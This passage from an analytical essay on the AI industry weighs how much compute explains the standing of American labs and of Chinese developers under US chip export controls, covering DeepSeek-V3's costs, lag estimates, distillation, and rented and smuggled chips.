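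Renting out the chips may also have been worth more to SpaceX than using them. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute". xAI has not given up, and its Grok 4.7 beat Gemini 4 Carbon in Artificial Analysis's tests of office work.

### Meta and Google

Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but it had no leading model. Second Thoughts blamed dysfunction and frequent leadership changes, and saw no obvious reason to expect Meta to catch up. Meta had changed its priorities in late 2025. Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very high pay and promised Meta's new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta also began renting compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

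About a year later, Muse Wonder scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching Google's best model before Gemini 4 Carbon, and led one of the nine tests outright. Meta is still well behind the leaders, but much closer than it had been. It already had the chips, then added researchers, new management and a larger share of compute for AI research, so its progress can't be credited to any one of these. Its progress suggests that a company with plenty of chips can catch up quickly once it fixes its other problems, while a company without them would also have to acquire chips.

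Google's position is harder to explain if compute decides the race. It had the most chips, and it invented the transformer. Yet in spring 2026 fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred Gemini for coding. Engineers at DeepMind preferred Anthropic's Claude, and several reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them stop using it. Google's researchers were also competing with one another for chips, and its many established products needed compute and attention.

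By November, Google had the leading model on Arena and had briefly led Artificial Analysis's index. Many users were enthusiastic about its newer Gemini 4 Neon, though Kan and colleagues thought it overrated. Google had a compute advantage both in the spring, when Gemini was behind, and in the autumn, when it was ahead, so compute alone can't explain the change. That advantage may explain how Google was able to keep trying for years. Second Thoughts had warned in May that it would be unwise to dismiss Google, partly because of its chips and its profits from other businesses.

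### An advantage that comes later

Eight months is a short time to judge OpenAI's memo. A model released in autumn 2026 depends on experiments and training that began months earlier, so OpenAI's largest additions of compute in 2026 may not affect its models until 2027. OpenAI also said in the memo that the gap in compute would widen. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and Anthropic has 7 or 8, the gap will be 4 or 5 gigawatts, up from half a gigawatt at the end of 2025.

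Catching up by renting compute may also become harder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow by outbidding other users, as Anthropic did for Colossus 1. If their combined share was 20%, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. Neither could then keep growing so fast unless the industry built much more compute or one company took compute from the other. At that point, a head start in reserving capacity would be worth more than it is today.

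But Anthropic is reserving capacity too. It expects to incur about $447.5 billion of its commitments before December 2030, and it largely cannot back out of those contracts. OpenAI's figure is larger, at roughly $750 billion for compute through 2030, but it is only what the company plans to spend. Parekh, citing The Information, counts at least 14.8 gigawatts in the deals Anthropic signed in the 11 months to September 2026.

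The prediction can still be tested at the end of 2027, when OpenAI should have the capacity it promised investors and Anthropic should have close to what the memo forecast. If compute is decisive, OpenAI should be winning customers whom Anthropic can't serve, or selling better models at a price Anthropic can't match. But OpenAI first has to pay for that capacity, and it expects to use up another $40 billion of cash in 2027. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its shares were listed.

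## Chinese developers under chip export controls

The five American companies chose how much compute to buy, so having more chips could have led to better models, or having better models could have led them to buy more chips. Chinese developers have had less choice because, since October 2022, the US government has restricted which AI chips they can buy, for reasons unrelated to how good any one laboratory is. The controls are therefore the closest thing to an experiment on how a shortage of compute affects a developer.

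### Four years of controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that computes as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the limits to the H800, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. The US government banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again under licence in July, as Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*.

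President Trump loosened the controls further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would now judge each application for such chips on its merits instead of presuming it should be denied. But the rule caps a product's shipments to China at half of what its maker sells for use in the United States, so the allowance shrinks as American customers move to newer chips. An American laboratory also has to test the chips, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that they would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entering the United States.

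Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out computing time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in South-East Asian data centres (Semafor, *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025).

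The rule in force since 19 November 2026 is aimed at this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

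$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}980 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also says that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

### How much less compute they have

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their survey and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only a minority of the world's capacity and counted chips by location, so China's share excluded what Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects such rentals to make up a quarter of China's AI compute by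 the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If rentals make up a quarter, China's 15% would rise to 20% and the ratio would fall to a little under four to one.

The gap between individual laboratories is probably larger. In November, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At that month's price of $7.19 an hour per B300, that sum would rent about 2,400 of the chips for a year. Anthropic spent 66 times as much as the value of that deal on compute in the third quarter.

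China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks chips and memory. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips they can't buy.

Leaders of Chinese laboratories have spoken openly about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. The shortage was also worse than chip counts suggest, because by his estimate the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker training methods and another factor of two to poorer use of data.

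At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute was perhaps 10 to 100 times larger than China's. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), warned that Chinese open models had created excitement but that the gap with the United States might be widening. Zhipu's shares had begun trading in Hong Kong two days earlier, which gave him a strong reason to sound more optimistic. Complaints about chips can help a company get state support, but that is a weak motive for telling new shareholders that the company is falling behind.

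### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and it became the best-known evidence that a developer didn't need a great deal of compute. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips.

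V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the standard approximation gives:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, has no such design and took about 31 million GPU hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. Yet V3 was at least as good. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives V3 a combined score of 94.1 on a set of tests, just behind 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even if general progress in methods cut the computing needed sixfold a year, it would account for only about a twofold saving in five months. So V3 was unusually efficient, at least compared with Meta's model.

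The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the cost of serving users. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai (between about 10% and 23%), DeepSeek's research compute would have cost a total of $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek could also use about 10,000 Nvidia A100s that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought before the controls began.

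V3 is therefore good evidence that a skilled team can train a competitive model with a few thousand chips, though it shows fairly little about what the team needed to learn how. The training run was small by the standard of the November 2026 rule, since a data centre just at the threshold could repeat it in about five months.

### The lag in late 2026

The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported in early 2024 that more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers put China at least a year behind in generative AI, while one investor put the lag at two to three years. The lag has since shrunk to months, but estimates of how many vary a good deal with the method used to measure it.

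*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest estimate of the lag. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days between a proprietary model first reaching the same score and the open-weight model's weights becoming public. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, was 130 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

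A lag measured on release day understates how far behind a developer is between releases, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Kimi K3 must have been about 200 days behind by the time its successor's weights came out. Raschka also points out that American laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

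Using its own index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI published a comparison in May 2026 that put the average lag for open-weight models from any country at four months since January 2026.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers can't see in advance. Developers may train on a public test's questions, even by accident, and can tune their models to do well on that kind of question. The public-benchmark figures therefore probably overstate how close Chinese models are in ordinary use.

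Recent scores are hard to compare over time. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index at its October launch, three points below Claude Opus 5.5. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported a score of 47, which was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had released a better model in between, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, and the unchanged Kimi model's score fell by eight points.

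Most of these comparisons cover models with public weights, so they can miss the best Chinese systems. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and kept its weights private. Bloomberg reported Alibaba's claim that the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but that claim is not a measurement of how far the model lags behind them.

One case in Raschka's figures counts against the view that chips decide the order. Amazon, which was not short of compute, released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. Ergo was 175 days behind, and Moonshot's model is about three months ahead of it. However, Amazon may not have put its best people or most of its chips into Ergo.

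### Why the lag isn't longer

How long should the lag be if compute were all that mattered? Suppose a leader has $R$ times as much training compute as a follower, and better methods make each operation $g$ times as effective each year. The follower matches the leader's present model after:

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ months}$$

| Leader's advantage in compute | Methods improve 6-fold a year | 16-fold | 60-fold |
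|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 times | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

The measured lags of two to ten months fit a fourfold gap in compute fairly well. If Lin's estimate of a 10- to 100-fold gap is closer for a single laboratory, the lags fit only at the higher rates of progress. Those rates are based on the most efficient models, so they may already include what followers learned from leaders. If Lin is right, then, Chinese developers must be benefiting from something besides their own chips and the field's general progress.

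Chinese developers may have become more efficient than their rivals because they had to. V3 supports this, and Z.ai similarly says that GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, matches models with three or four times as many parameters. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a partial counterexample, since it came closer to the frontier than K3 had at least partly because Moonshot found more compute to train it. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it appears to use the same base model as K3, and that Moonshot says K3.1 Pro received substantially more compute for reinforcement learning.

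#### Distillation

Another explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project it describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because an American model solves a hard problem once, at some expense, and the Chinese team can reuse the solution as often as it likes.

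The saving can be large. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, an invented figure, the total would be 400 billion tokens. That is under 3% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, so it could not replace pretraining. But at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, it would cost about $8 million, which is very little for worked solutions from one of the best models. Such examples help most after pretraining, which is where the leading developers now use most of their compute. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 5% of their compute for post-training in early 2024 and would use 55% by the end of 2026.

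A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed improved safeguards. The new chip rule had only just taken effect, so it can't explain much of the delay. Safeguards slowed Moonshot too, and it began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. This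 suggests distillation matters a good deal, though the accounts come from unnamed people and GLM-5.5 is only one delayed model.

If distillation is important, the small lag depends partly on the leader's compute, because the follower needs fewer chips only after the leader has used a great many to produce the answers. Since distillation also requires a stronger model to copy from, it can keep a laboratory within a few months of the leader but gives it no obvious way to get ahead. This fits Epoch AI's finding that no Chinese model has reached the frontier.

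#### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese developers also have more American chips than the controls were meant to allow. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Singh, who reports this claim, does not give DePue's evidence for it. Moonshot's dependence on foreign compute is better documented. The company rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that capacity inside China couldn't replace those providers.

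Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips to China's supply. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Ten thousand chips would hardly matter to the industry, but the number at the top of the range could supply several frontier laboratories.

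#### Published research

Chinese developers have also learned from published American work. 01.AI, which briefly had the top-ranked open model in November 2023, built on technology from Meta's Llama. Such work helps explain how Chinese companies got started, but it explains less of their later progress, because their lag is shorter than it was in early 2024 even though the leading American laboratories now publish few of their methods.

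Chinese laboratories share methods. DeepSeek published the design and weights of DeepSeek-V3, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used a very close variant of that design. When one laboratory runs the experiments and several use the results, each needs less compute for research. American laboratories that keep their methods secret have to repeat some of each other's work, although they can read what the Chinese laboratories publish.

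### Serving customers

A shortage of compute may hurt a developer's service before it hurts its models. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model was about four months behind the frontier and very popular, but DeepSeek lacked the server capacity to meet demand. For almost three weeks, it stopped selling credit for its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models.

Lin described the same pressure at Alibaba, where he said just meeting customers' needs took up most of the company's compute, while American laboratories put a large amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models. Anthropic reportedly uses about a quarter of its compute for paying customers. If Anthropic had 100 units of compute and a Chinese rival had 10, and the rival used six of them for customers, Anthropic would have 75 left for research and the rival four, so a tenfold gap in total compute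 would become an almost 19-fold gap in research compute.

Moonshot's pricing, however, suggests that it has enough compute to meet demand, since a developer that was turning customers away would normally charge more. Willison reports that its K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But Moonshot may have little choice, because once the model's weights are public, anyone with enough chips can run it and charge less.

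Publishing weights also helps Chinese developers get around the chip shortage. An American cloud company can run a Chinese model on chips the model's developer can't buy, and so reach customers the developer couldn't have served. But the cloud company keeps the revenue, and may also keep the record of what users asked and whether they were satisfied. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on such feedback. In that case, a shortage of chips for serving customers would eventually affect the quality of Chinese developers' models too.

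### Why this is only a rough experiment

Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been with all the chips they wanted. The first export controls came less than two months before ChatGPT, when no Chinese company had a comparable product, so there is almost no earlier period to compare with their progress under the controls.

The export controls have also been partial, and the rules have changed almost every year. Chinese developers had stocks of chips from before the ban, bought weaker ones legally and rented better ones abroad. Their models learned from American ones, so they benefited indirectly from American computing power. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of the controls by comparing Chinese and American developers.

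State funding makes up for some of what the controls took away. Tobin reports that the Chinese government has spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 on a fund for the semiconductor industry, and local governments subsidise AI startups. Chinese laboratories are smaller, though, and pay less. Qian puts DeepSeek's staff at the end of 2025 at a twentieth of Anthropic's, and Chinese salaries at roughly an eighth of American ones. With so few people, DeepSeek might not have much less compute per researcher than Anthropic. But the staffing gap is partly a result of the controls, because researchers are less keen to join a laboratory where they can't try out their ideas, as Qian notes.

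These flaws mostly make compute look less important than it is. If a lab stays close to the frontier with the help of rented Blackwell chips and Claude's answers, its success doesn't show what it could do without them.

### After November 2026

The new rule should test more clearly whether losing compute sets a developer back. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and it expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A source told Reuters that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. A longer interval would increase Moonshot's average lag, which is the lag on release day plus half the time until the next release. If the release-day lag is about 80 days, between those of K3 and K3.1 Pro, the average would rise from 5.6 months to 8.6. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that the gap could reach nine months.

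This calculation may underestimate how far Moonshot would fall behind, since with less compute its model would probably already be further behind on release day. It may also overestimate how far China as a whole would fall behind, because Alibaba or DeepSeek could release a better model in the meantime. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their chips for training. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies worldwide, so a European data centre would need a licence for any chips it acquired to provide more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute.

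American policy could change again before K4 is ready. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trump suggested that month that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, after better ones have replaced them (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Even if the rule stays as it is and K4 is late, it will be hard to tell whether the rule caused the delay, because American laboratories made distillation more difficult in the same autumn that the government cut off rented chips.
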